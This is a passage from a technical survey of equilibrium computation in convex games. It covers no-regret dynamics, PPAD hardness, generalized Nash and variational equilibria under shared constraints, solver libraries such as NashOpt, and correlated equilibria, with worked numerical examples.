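In other convex games, averaging can fail. In the quadratic game with a = 2 from the previous section, players could alternate between the two corner equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Player 1's average cost would then be −1/4, while any fixed action would have averaged at least 0, so its regret is negative, as is player 2's. But the average joint action, (1/2, 1/2), is not an equilibrium, because each player has a cost of 1/8 there and could reduce it to 0 by choosing 0. No-regret play does guarantee an approximate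 coarse correlated equilibrium. If a coordinator draws one of the T rounds at random, no player can save more than Rᵢ(T)/T on average by committing beforehand to a fixed action.

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives a method in which each player needs only the gradients of its own cost. When every player uses it, regret grows only logarithmically.

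- The player adds a scale λ between 0 and 1 to its action and chooses a pair (λ, y), where y is λ times an allowed action.
- It picks the pair that minimises the total of past linearised costs, counting the latest one twice as a forecast, plus a logarithmic penalty that keeps λ and the entries of y away from zero.
- It plays y/λ.

The extra variable prevents one player's negative regret from offsetting another's positive regret. Optimistic methods control the *sum* of the players' regrets, because a player's slopes change only if the others move, and each player's own movement reduces its regret bound. But the sum can be small even when one player has a large positive regret, if another has a large negative one. In the enlarged space, each player's regret equals its ordinary regret if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

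If gradients are bounded by B and Lipschitz with constant L, each player has d variables, and no action has entries whose absolute values add up to more than S, then

Rᵢ(T) ≤ 12BS + 256(d + 1) max{nLS², 2BS} log T

For the two chemical firms, B = 12, L = 2 and S = 6, so the bound is 864 + 73,728 log T. It guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about a million rounds, although a few dozen simple gradient steps find this game's equilibrium to several digits. The theorem is useful because it covers every convex game with smooth costs, including non-monotone ones. An adaptive version still keeps regret of order √T against hostile opponents.

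For finite games, several 2026 papers removed the logarithm, so a player's total regret stays below a fixed number however many rounds are played. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) obtained a bound proportional to n²¹ log⁴ d for n players with d options each. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently obtained n³ log² d. Both methods forecast the next payoffs from many past rounds, and the number of past rounds they use grows with the number of players.

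Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, give a method that needs only the previous round and prove a regret bound of 96√n(2 + log d) for payoffs between 0 and 1. For two players with ten options each, the bound is about 584, so the average regret is below 0.01 after 58,400 rounds. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, match the dependence on n and d with a method that also runs efficiently on tree games such as poker. A player takes smaller steps when doing unusually well, which keeps the other players' costs predictable. With a constant step size, the same basic method's regret can grow exponentially in nd. All four papers assume that players see the exact expected payoff of every option, and none extends constant regret to general convex costs.

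Low regret also does not guarantee that the players' strategies are near an equilibrium at any given moment. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) shows that popular optimistic methods that weight all past rounds equally can stay far from equilibrium for arbitrarily long, even in zero-sum games with two options per player.

### The worst case

No algorithm can write down every equilibrium exactly. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites finite three-player games with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and four-player games whose equilibrium probabilities cannot be expressed even with roots. So the practical problem is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium.

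PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate efficiently into the following task. We are given one end of a path in a huge directed graph, where each node has at most one predecessor and one successor, and a program that computes them. The task is to find another end of a path. Another end always exists, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a fast algorithm for it would solve every other problem in PPAD quickly.

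Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a finite game is PPAD-hard even with two players if ε shrinks exponentially, or only polynomially, as the number of options grows. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that for games with many players, the problem is hard even for some constant ε. Every finite game is a convex game, so general convex games are at least as hard. Papadimitriou and colleagues settled whether the problem is still in PPAD for general convex costs and whether it becomes easier if every player always has a unique best response.

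To show that the problem is in PPAD, they follow the existence proof with Kakutani's theorem. For each joint action x, they consider the joint actions y that come within ε of minimising

Σᵢ fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + γ|y|²

The near-minimisers form a convex set that contains a small ball, so the ellipsoid method can work with it, whereas the exact minimiser is a single point that a computer cannot represent precisely. The quadratic term makes the set change gradually with x. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that finding a point close to its own set of near-minimisers is a PPAD problem. If γ is small enough, every player's regret at such a point is at most 3ε. The costs need not be differentiable, as long as their slopes are bounded.

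### Why strongly convex costs do not help

The hardness proof starts from a circuit problem that earlier work had proved PPAD-complete. There are n numbers between 0 and 1, each with a rule that sets it either to 1 or to max(0, a − b), where a and b are two of the n numbers. Applying all the rules to a list x gives a new list M(x), and the task is to find an x that differs from M(x) by at most a small constant c in every entry. For example, the rules u = 1 and v = max(0, u − v) have the solution u = 1 and v = 1/2.

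Papadimitriou and colleagues turn this into a game in three steps.

1. They replace max(0, a − b) by a polynomial in a − b that stays between 0 and 1 and differs from it by at most c/2. Its degree depends on c but not on n. Call the resulting map M̃.
2. Two players each choose a list of n numbers from [0, 1]. Player 1's cost is |x₁ − M̃(x₂)|², so it tries to apply the rules to player 2's list. Player 2's cost is |x₂ − x₁|², so it tries to copy player 1's list.
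3. Each player could reach a cost of 0, so its regret equals its cost. If both regrets are at most c²/16, x₁ is within c/4 of M̃(x₂) and x₂ is within c/4 of x₁. Hence x₂ is within c/2 of M̃(x₂) and within c of M(x₂), which solves the circuit problem.

Each cost is a polynomial of constant degree and is strongly convex in the player's own action, and the action sets are boxes. Each player's best response has an explicit formula, so the difficulty comes entirely from the interaction between players. Repeated best response applies M̃ at each step, and in the example with u and v it makes v alternate between values near 0 and 1.

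These games cannot all be monotone unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, because extragradient would solve the monotone ones to constant accuracy in a polynomial number of rounds. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) extends the hardness result to certain correlated equilibria of similar games. The section on correlated recommendations covers those equilibria.

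In splittable routing, if link times have the form az + b and are the same for all players, the equilibrium minimises a convex potential, the sum over links of ½a(Σᵢxᵢ² + z²) + bz, so a standard solver finds it. Klimm and Warode (2020) prove in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that computing an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete if a and b can differ between players, as they would if trucks and cars slowed down differently on the same road. With two players, the game is still strongly monotone if their values of a on each link differ by a factor of less than about 13.9, so the hard cases need greater differences or more players.

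Klimm and Warode also give an algorithm that follows the equilibrium as the players' demands grow from zero. Its path consists of straight segments and turns when a player starts or stops using a link. When players have different link times, the path may have to pass through lower demands on the way to higher ones, and the number of segments can be exponential.

Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is usually harder than finding any equilibrium. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a splittable routing game has an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given limit.

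Papadimitriou and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute an equilibrium under Rosen's uniqueness condition, and suspect that it is easier than PPAD in general. If the players' weights in that condition are known, multiplying each player's part of F by its weight gives a monotone problem with the same solutions, and the ellipsoid method applies. The difficulty arises when suitable weights exist but are unknown.

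## Constraints that players share

In the games so far, each player chose from a set that the others could not change, but many real limits apply to several players at once. Two freight companies may share a link of fixed capacity, two factories may fall under one emissions cap, and several controllers may have to keep one temperature within a safe range. The more one player takes, the less the others can choose. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, mention as another example the loading limits of power lines and transformers, which are usually nonlinear.

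### Generalized Nash equilibrium

Suppose a regulator limits the two chemical firms to a total output of 6. If firm 2 produces 4, firm 1 can produce at most 2. Write Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for the set of actions that player i can take when the others play x₋ᵢ. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint action x* that satisfies all the constraints and at which

fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every xᵢ in Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ*)

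A player's regret likewise counts only the switches that the others' actions leave open to it.

When each firm had its own cap of 3, the only equilibrium was (3, 3). Under the joint cap of 6, the equilibria are all the ways to split a total output of 6 between the firms, including (6, 0) and (0, 6), because neither firm wants to cut its output and the cap stops both from raising it. At every split, the price is 6 and the firms together earn 36.

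### Joint convexity

Most of the theory assumes that the constraints define a single convex set C of joint actions, and that player i can choose any xᵢ for which (xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) lies in C. Such a game is called jointly convex. The cap x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 defines such a set, as does any list of inequalities gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 in which each gⱼ is convex in all the players' actions together.

A weaker assumption is that each player's own set is convex when the others' actions are fixed. Suppose two players choose from [0, 2], with costs (xᵢ − 2)² and the shared constraint x₁x₂ ≤ 1. Each player's set is an interval for every choice by the other, but the joint set is not convex, because it contains (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) but not their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). Every point on the curve x₁x₂ = 1 between those two points is a generalized Nash equilibrium, yet the variational inequality over the joint set has no solution.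 On a compact convex set it would have one, because the pseudo-gradient is continuous.

A constraint can also apply to only one player. Suppose both players choose from [0, 1] and have cost (xᵢ − 1)². Player 1 must keep x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂, but player 2 has no such constraint. Player 2 therefore chooses 1, which forces player 1 to choose 0, so the only equilibrium is (0, 1). Games of this kind lead to a quasi-variational inequality, in which the feasible set depends on the point being tested. Debreu's 1952 theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if each player's feasible set is always compact, convex and nonempty, and varies continuously with the other players' actions.

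### A segment of equilibria

Now suppose the limit applies to both players. Their costs are (x₁ − 1)² and (x₂ − 1)², both actions are nonnegative, and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Each player's cost is lowest at 1, so the player's best response is to take all the capacity the other leaves. The generalized Nash equilibria are exactly the points of the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1. Without the limit, the game would be strongly monotone, and its only equilibrium would be (1, 1).

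The value each player places on a little more capacity changes along the segment. If x₁ is positive, player 1's first-order condition is 2(x₁ − 1) + λ₁ = 0, so its multiplier for the shared constraint is λ₁ = 2(1 − x₁). Similarly, λ₂ = 2(1 − x₂). If the multipliers must be equal, then x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 and both multipliers equal 1.

Rosen's normalized equilibrium gives each player a positive weight rᵢ and requires r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂. With weights (1, 2), the condition is 1 − x₁ = 2(1 − x₂), and the equilibrium is (1/3, 2/3).

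| Equilibrium | λ₁ | λ₂ | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | 2/3 | (1, 2) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1.8 | (9, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 or more | None |

In this game a player's share of the capacity equals its share of the total weight. Positive weights can therefore select any interior point of the segment, but neither end.

### Deriving the variational equilibrium

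Let C be the set of joint actions that satisfy every constraint, and let F be the pseudo-gradient. A variational equilibrium is a point x* in C with

F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C

Every such point is a generalized Nash equilibrium, by the same tangent argument as for ordinary equilibria.

The converse fails because C also allows moves that no player can make alone. At (0.9, 0.1), F is (−0.2, −1.8). The inner product of F with the move to (0.8, 0.2) is 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16, so (0.9, 0.1) does not solve the variational inequality. It is still an equilibrium, because player 1 has no reason to give up capacity and player 2 cannot use that capacity while player 1 is using it.

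The equal multipliers follow from the same inequality. It says that x* minimises the linear function F(x*)·y over C. This is one optimisation problem, so each shared constraint gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 has one multiplier λⱼ. Leaving out constraints that concern a single player, the optimality conditions are

F(x*) + Σⱼ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x*) = 0

λⱼ ≥ 0, gⱼ(x*) ≤ 0, λⱼgⱼ(x*) = 0

Player i's part of the first line is

∇ᵢfᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ λⱼ∇ᵢgⱼ(x*) = 0

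which is player i's own first-order condition, with the same λⱼ as everyone else's. Conversely, if all players satisfy their conditions with common multipliers, stacking those conditions gives the ones above. As with a single player's conditions, the multipliers are sure to exist only under an extra assumption, such as a joint action that satisfies every shared constraint strictly. For weighted equilibria, we replace ∇ᵢfᵢ by rᵢ∇ᵢfᵢ and divide by rᵢ. Player i's multiplier is then λⱼ/rᵢ, so a player with twice the weight faces half the price.

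If C is compact and convex, a variational equilibrium exists, by the same Brouwer argument as for convex Markov games. If the game is also strictly monotone, the variational equilibrium is unique, even if there are many generalized equilibria. Rosen's uniqueness theorem covers the weighted versions.

Harwood and Papageorgiou call the variational equilibrium "normalized" and define it, without slopes or multipliers, as a point x* that minimises the sum of fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) over all y in C. For convex, differentiable costs the two definitions agree, since the gradient of that sum at y = x* is F(x*). Their definition also applies to yes-or-no choices. It is easier to compute with than the definition of a generalized equilibrium, because the alternatives to a candidate always come from the same set C instead of a set that changes with every candidate.

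### One price for everyone

In the segment example, the common multiplier is 1. If an operator replaces the limit with a charge of 1 per unit of capacity, each player minimises (xᵢ − 1)² + xᵢ and chooses 1/2, so together they use exactly the capacity available. At a price of 0.5, each would choose 0.75, and together they would exceed the capacity.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) treats the price as the action of an additional player. This player chooses λ ≥ 0 and has cost −λ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in the example, so it gains by raising the price when demand exceeds capacity and lowering it when capacity is left over. Each of the other players adds λ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to its own cost. The action sets no longer depend on one another, and the ordinary Nash equilibria of the enlarged game correspond to the variational equilibria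 of the original one.

This construction depends on a price that nobody charges in the original game. At (0.9, 0.1) neither player can gain by deviating, so this point is a generalized equilibrium and player 1 has no reason to move towards an equal split. The outcome also depends on whether the players choose in turn or at the same time. If they start at (0, 0) and choose in turn, whoever goes first takes all the capacity. If both respond to (0, 0) at the same time, each chooses 1 and together they use twice the capacity.

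One answer is that the players would trade. At (0.9, 0.1), a little more capacity is worth 1.8 per unit to player 2 and 0.2 per unit to player 1. If costs are in money and player 1 owns its 0.9, it can sell 0.4 units at a price of 1, which brings both players to 1/2 and leaves each better off by 0.16. Any starting division leads to the same split at the same price, although whoever owns more at the start ends up richer. But the game itself does not include property rights or payments, and a different rule, such as first come, first served, would lead to another point on the segment.

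The variational equilibrium, which requires equal multipliers, also depends on the units of the costs. Doubling player 2's cost changes none of the generalized equilibria, but it moves the variational equilibrium from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3), just as a weight of 2 does. This is not a problem if all costs are in euros. But if one player minimises delay and another fuel, equal multipliers have no obvious meaning, and the choice of scales determines how the capacity is divided.

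The same issue arises in algorithms. In the method of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, each player can compute the price itself, because all players see how far the joint action is above or below the limit. However, they must agree on a starting price or have a coordinator announce the current one. If the two players in the example started with prices 1 apart and always changed them by equal amounts, the prices would stay 1 apart, and the players could settle at (1/4, 3/4).

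The objection is weaker when one designer programs all the controllers, as in a robot team, or when a grid operator bills everyone at the same rate. For independent firms under a cap without tradable permits, the variational equilibrium is one of many possible predictions.

### Learning from values and slopes

Projecting each player's action onto its own set is usually easy, but projecting a joint action onto the shared set C requires information about every player and, if the constraints are nonlinear, solving another optimisation problem. Recent methods avoid that projection.

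Tatarenko and Kamgarpour assume linear shared constraints, compact action sets and a strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz pseudo-gradient. Each player observes only its own cost and the values of the constraint functions after every joint action, not the formulas behind them. It therefore adds random noise to its action and estimates the slope of its cost from how the cost changes. The enlarged game, in which an extra player sets the price on the shared constraints, is monotone but not strongly monotone, because that player's cost is linear in the price. The method therefore adds a term that pulls the price towards zero and fades over time.

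With one observation per round, the expected squared distance from the variational equilibrium falls almost as fast as t^(−1/4), so reducing the typical distance tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. A second observation at the undisturbed action improves the rate to almost t^(−1/2), and the same reduction then takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Without shared constraints, the best known rates are t^(−1/2) with one observation and t^(−1) with two. In a small test with two agents steering a system with two states, the second observation cut the number of rounds needed to come close to the equilibrium from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

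Nonlinear constraints cause trouble for methods that update prices. The price multiplies the slope of the constraint, so when that slope varies, the enlarged game has no single Lipschitz constant and a fixed step size may fail. Tatarenko and colleagues dispense with prices and use a smooth penalty Ψ that is zero when all shared constraints hold and positive otherwise. In each round the players take the step

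xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ − γ∇Ψ(xᵗ) − ηεₜF(xᵗ))

where P projects each action onto the player's own set, γ and η are fixed, and εₜ shrinks to zero. The constraints come first in the long run, and the players' own interests decide among the points that satisfy them.

Suppose the penalty Ψ in the segment example is half the squared excess over the capacity, and the players' costs have weight τ relative to it. The equilibrium is then x₁ = x₂ = (1 + 2τ)/(2 + 2τ), which is about 0.545 for τ = 0.1 and 0.505 for τ = 0.01. The slope of the penalty divided by τ is about 0.91 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, approaching the price of 1. As τ shrinks, the players approach the variational equilibrium because they all face the same penalty, so this ratio acts as a common price.

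Tatarenko and colleagues assume a strongly monotone game, convex constraints and a penalty with a Lipschitz gradient. They also assume that, within any bounded region, a point's distance from the feasible set C is at most proportional to its constraint violation. The squared distance to the equilibrium then falls as t^(−2/3), or as t^(−1) if this bound holds everywhere, as it does for linear constraints. In a second version of the method, players communicate only with their neighbours, and each keeps an estimate of everyone's actions. The squared distance then falls as t^(−1) if the action sets are bounded.

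In tests on 20 random games with 10 players, 30 variables and 500 nonlinear constraints, only 3 of which were active at the equilibrium, the first version came closer to the equilibrium in the same computing time than two competitors, one that updates 500 prices and one that projects onto C in every round. Such games suit the first version because it does not have to maintain a price for each inactive constraint.

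If the game is only monotone, requiring equal multipliers may still leave more than one equilibrium. Tatarenko and Hacker (2026), in *Tikhonov regularization for monotone v-GNE problems with non-linear constraints*, give the example of two power plants that share the emission limit 2x₁² + ½x₂² ≤ 2 and each have cost ½(x₁ + x₂ − 2)² for missing a demand of 2. Every pair (t, 2 − t) with t between 0 and 0.8 is a variational equilibrium, and both plants' costs are zero at all of them. The equilibria differ in transmission losses, which are proportional to x₁² + x₂². This sum ranges from 2.08 at (0.8, 1.2) to 4 at (0, 2).

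Tatarenko and Hacker add a small multiple of x to the pseudo-gradient and shrink that multiple towards zero over the rounds, which selects the variational equilibrium closest to the origin. In each round the method linearises one randomly chosen constraint, so the computation per round does not grow with the number of constraints. The players converge to the selected equilibrium in mean square, but there is no proven convergence rate.

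In the power plant example, the new method approached (0.8, 1.2) from all 20 starting points, over 150,000 rounds. Two established methods found an equilibrium after a median of 61 and 71 evaluations, but only 4 of the 20 runs ended near (0.8, 1.2). In a market with 30 suppliers and 200 constraints, the new method found an equilibrium 2 to 4.5 times faster than the same two methods. For that test, however, Tatarenko and Hacker made the added term so small that the method did not approach the selected equilibrium during the run.

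### Solvers that know every cost function

*NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026) describes a Python library that solves the first-order conditions of all players at once. The solution can be any generalized equilibrium if each player has its own multipliers for the shared constraints, and it is a variational equilibrium if all players use the same multipliers.

The NashOpt library solves nonlinear games by turning their first-order conditions into a least-squares problem. These conditions require a constraint's multiplier a and its slack b to be nonnegative, with at least one of them zero. NashOpt replaces this requirement with the equation √(a² + b²) − a − b = 0, which has exactly the same solutions, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. It does not check whether the first-order conditions are sufficient, so a solution may not be an equilibrium. Bemporad recommends testing the solution by computing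 each player's best response, as for ordinary equilibria.

For quadratic costs and linear constraints, a yes-or-no variable records whether each constraint is active, and a mixed-integer program searches over the combinations of active constraints. To find another equilibrium, the library excludes the combination it just found and solves again. In an example with three players, two variables each and four shared constraints, the library found three equilibria, each in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. In the first, player 1 moves from (0, 0), its preferred point, to about (11.1, 2.8) to satisfy a constraint that the other two players ignore. In the second and third, player 1 stays at (0, 0) and the other players adjust. At the variational equilibrium, player 1 moves to about (0.36, 0.04) and all three players contribute.

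On random quadratic games, the mixed-integer method was about a hundred times faster than least squares. It slowed down as the number of shared constraints grew to 300, since each constraint adds a binary variable.

*Towards A Goldfarb-Idnani Variant for Strongly Monotone Linear-Quadratic Games* (Bemporad, 2026) adapts a classic method for quadratic programs for use in control problems where a new game arrives at every time step. Its solver, GoldNash, first computes the equilibrium without the inequality constraints. It then repeatedly adds the most violated constraint, adjusts the multipliers, and drops any constraint whose multiplier reaches zero, until no constraint is violated.

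If the game is strongly monotone, the method's steps remain well defined even when the game's matrix is not symmetric, but the guarantee of success does not carry over. In a quadratic program, an objective value improves as the method proceeds, which prevents it from returning to an earlier set of active constraints. A game without a potential has no such objective, so the method could cycle.

GoldNash nevertheless solved every random instance in the tests. On games with 100 players, 500 variables, 1,000 shared inequalities and 50 equations, it took 38 milliseconds on average, while DR-DAQP, which combines active sets with a splitting method, took 135. Without the equations, GoldNash took 11 milliseconds and DR-DAQP took 10. DR-DAQP was faster on most of the smaller games and also did very well in a simulated control problem with three players.

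## Correlated recommendations in convex games

A common price steers players by changing their costs, whereas a routing app can steer drivers by recommending routes, without changing their costs, and can correlate its recommendations across drivers. The recommendations are stable if no player gains by deviating from them. This definition depends on which deviations are considered, and in a game with infinitely many actions, several definitions lie between the weakest and the strongest.

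### Reacting to a recommendation and ignoring it

A coordinator draws a joint action x from a probability distribution μ that all players know, and privately sends each player i its own part, xᵢ. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, no player can lower its average cost by applying a rule φ to its recommendation:

E[fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[fᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every rule φ from Xᵢ to Xᵢ

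E is the average over the coordinator's draw, and φ can be any measurable function. Measurability is a technical condition that makes the average meaningful. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the inequality has to hold only for constant rules, φ(xᵢ) = yᵢ. A player may reject the advice and commit to one action, but must decide before seeing the advice.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with only one possible recommendation. Choosing at random among several Nash equilibria also gives a correlated equilibrium. In the market with economies of scale, the coordinator can choose (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. A firm that receives the recommendation 1 knows that its rival received 0, so it has no reason to deviate. Each firm earns 1/4 on average, compared with 1/18 at the symmetric equilibrium (1/3, 1/3).

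The example of the two chemical firms illustrates the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the coordinator recommends (6, 2) or (2, 6) with equal probability. The price is 4 in both cases, so a firm earns 24 or 8, and 16 on average, which is also its profit at the Nash equilibrium (4, 4). A firm that ignores the recommendation and always makes y faces a rival that makes 4 on average, so it earns y(8 − y) on average, which is at most 16. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a firm told to make 6 knows that its rival makes 2, and it can earn 25 instead of 24 by making 5. A firm told to make 2 can earn 9 instead of 8 by making 3. The distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

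Coarse correlated equilibrium suits a freight company that lets the coordinator's software do its dispatching, but it is less convincing for a company that reads the advice before deciding.

### From constant rules to all rules

Gordon and colleagues place these two definitions at the ends of a scale. For any set Φ of rules, a distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no player gains by a rule in Φ. A larger set gives a stronger equilibrium. For multilinear games they study five sets, each containing the one before it:

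- A constant rule ignores the recommendation.
- An extensive-form rule applies to games played on a tree. The player follows the recommended plan until the plan calls for a particular move, and then switches to a plan of its own. In the earlier tree, where a player picks a₁ or a₂ and after a₂ picks a₃ or a₄, one such rule replaces a₁ by a₂ followed by a₃.
- A linear rule has the form φ(x) = Mx + b and maps the action set into itself. In a tree game it acts on the sequence weights. It can replace the plan "a₂, then a₃" by a₁ and leave "a₂, then a₄" alone. No extensive-form rule can do this, because the player would have to know its second recommendation before making its first move.
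- A finite-element rule cuts a polytope into simplices that use only the polytope's own corners. It sends each corner to any allowed action and interpolates linearly inside each piece. On a square, it can send (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the other two corners to (1, 1). A linear rule cannot, because the centre is the midpoint of both diagonals and would have to go to two places.
- An unrestricted rule can treat every recommendation separately, which gives correlated equilibrium.

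If the coordinator recommends only corners, finite-element rules are as powerful as unrestricted ones, because they can map each corner to any point in the polytope. The two differ only when the coordinator recommends other points. On [0, 1], an unrestricted rule can map 1/2 to 1 and both ends to 0, but a finite-element rule that maps both ends to 0 must also map 1/2 to 0.

### Learning a rule and playing its fixed point

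An ordinary no-regret method protects a player only against constant rules. Gordon and colleagues turn such a method into one that protects against any suitable set Φ. In each round t:

1. The player holds a rule φₜ and finds an action aₜ that the rule leaves almost unchanged, so φₜ(aₜ) ≈ aₜ.
2. It plays aₜ and observes its cost function lₜ for this round.
3. It assigns every rule φ in Φ the cost lₜ(φ(aₜ)), which is what it would have paid by applying φ to its action.
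4. It passes these costs to an ordinary no-regret method, whose "actions" are the rules in Φ, and receives the next rule, φₜ₊₁.

Step 4 ensures that the chosen rules cost little more in total than any single rule φ:

Σₜ lₜ(φₜ(aₜ)) ≤ Σₜ lₜ(φ(aₜ)) + an amount that grows more slowly than T

By step 1, φₜ(aₜ) is almost aₜ, so the left side is almost the player's actual total cost. The player therefore saves almost nothing per round by applying φ throughout. The no-regret method works because the cost of a rule is convex in the rule. This holds because φ(a) is linear in φ, even if φ is not linear in a.

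A linear rule on [0, 1] is determined by the points u and v to which it sends 0 and 1, and its fixed point is u/(1 + u − v). Suppose the player starts with u = v = 0.5, so it plays 0.5, and takes gradient steps of size 0.2. If its cost has slope 1, both u and v fall to 0.4, and it plays 0.4. If the slope is then −1, u rises to 0.52 and v to 0.48. The player's next action is again 0.5, but its rule now raises low actions and lowers high ones, which a player that learned only a constant action could not represent.

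For a player who chooses probabilities over k options, a linear rule is a table showing where to move each option's probability. The rule's fixed point gives the long-run frequencies of a Markov chain. For linear rules on a d-dimensional cube, an earlier method by Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale takes time that grows with the number of corners of the set of rules, (2d)ᵈ. With d = 10, there are about ten trillion corners. Gordon and colleagues instead work with the rule's matrix, which has only 100 entries.

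If all players use a no-Φ-regret method, the empirical distribution of their past plays approaches the set of Φ-equilibria. In multilinear games on polytopes, the players can reach full correlated equilibrium. Each one learns a finite-element rule, computes its fixed point, and plays a random corner, with probabilities that make the average equal the fixed point. On the square, the point (1/3, 2/3) becomes a draw from (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with probability 1/3 each. However, each player must learn an image for every corner, and a d-dimensional cube has 2ᵈ corners.

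Plain gradient steps also protect against some non-constant rules. Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, identify the rules φ that gradient steps control as those for which x − φ(x) is the gradient of some function Ψ. This works because, away from the boundary, a step moves the player by −hgₜ, where gₜ is the slope of its cost and h the step size. The saving from φ in round t is at most gₜ·∇Ψ(xₜ), which equals the drop in Ψ during the step, divided by h, up to an error that depends on the curvature of Ψ. The drops telescope to at most the range of Ψ, so the total saving grows no faster than √T if h is proportional to 1/√T. For a constant rule, Ψ is half the squared distance to the constant.

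Each chemical firm used the rule φ(x) = x/2 + 2 against the coin toss, and x − φ(x) is the gradient of (x − 4)²/4. Firms that take small gradient steps therefore cannot keep producing this distribution.

Soleymani and colleagues also compare the resulting equilibrium with full correlated equilibrium. The two coincide when the distribution uses finitely many joint actions, and also when every player chooses from an interval and costs are continuous. They differ for some distributions over a continuum of two-dimensional actions. These results apply only to exact equilibria. A rule that treats neighbouring recommendations very differently needs a strongly curved Ψ, so its regret may take many rounds to become small.

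### A coordinator that learns from reported regrets

In these methods every player adjusts its own actions. Fang and colleagues instead let a coordinator do the learning, although it does not know the players' cost functions. The coordinator fixes N joint actions, called basis actions, and varies only the weights w with which it draws them. For each choice of weights, it announces the distribution and each player reports its correlated regret, the average cost it would save by committing to its best fixed action:

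rᵢ(w) = Σₖ wₖfᵢ(xᵏ) − min over yᵢ in Xᵢ of Σₖ wₖfᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢᵏ)

A player can compute its regret by solving one convex program, without revealing its cost function. The coordinator looks for the weights that minimise the players' average regret.

The coordinator uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that take a lot of time or computation to evaluate. A statistical model predicts the average regret for weights the coordinator has not tried, and the uncertainty of each prediction. The coordinator then tries the weights with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. To choose the basis, Fang and colleagues maximise the smallest distance between any two joint actions, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in link flows. They solve this nonconvex problem approximately through a sequence of convex ones.

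The test uses the Sioux Falls routing game mentioned earlier, with BPR travel times. One version has two players and 10 basis actions, and another has four players and 15. Each player's cost is its total travel time divided by what that time would be on empty roads. The baseline is the same method with random basis actions, each of which minimises a linear function with random coefficients.

Averaged over ten simulations, the players' regrets fell within relatively few queries. In the four-player game, the spread-out basis led to regrets about ten times smaller than the random basis did. The experiment compared two ways of choosing the basis, not two optimisers, so it does not test Fang and colleagues' claim that Bayesian optimisation saves queries. They also have no bound on the approximation error and do not know how the choice of basis scales to larger games. The method assumes that players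 report their regrets honestly, but a player who prefers one basis action could overstate its regret under the others.

### A flaw in the equivalence theorem

The method relies on a theorem by Fang and colleagues that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive correlated regret. Every correlated equilibrium does meet this condition, because no player can gain by deviating from it under any rule, including a constant one. But the converse is false. In the chemical firms example, both firms have zero regret under the coin toss, yet both gain by reacting to their recommendations.

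The same counterexample works in a routing game. In the network with two links, where link A takes as many hours as it carries units and link B takes 2 hours, the players have the same costs as the chemical firms, up to a change of units and a constant. Suppose the coordinator recommends that the players send (1, 1/3) or (1/3, 1) over A with equal probability. Each player then has an average cost of 14/9 hours, and no fixed split would lower it. But a player that sends 5/6 when told 1, and 1/2 when told 1/3, saves 1/36 of an hour.

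The error is in one step of the proof. Fang and colleagues take an arbitrary rule and average the actions it produces, separately for each joint action of the other players. By Jensen's inequality, these averages cost no more than the rule itself. The proof then claims that the best fixed action costs no more than these averages, which does not follow because a fixed action cannot change with the others' actions as the averages do. In the example, the average is 5/6 when the other player sends 1/3, and 1/2 when it sends 1. These averages cost 55/36 hours, while the best fixed action costs 56/36. The theorem does hold if the players' recommendations are independent, because a player then learns nothing about the others from its own. The September 2025 version of the paper contains the faulty step, and no correction seems to have followed.

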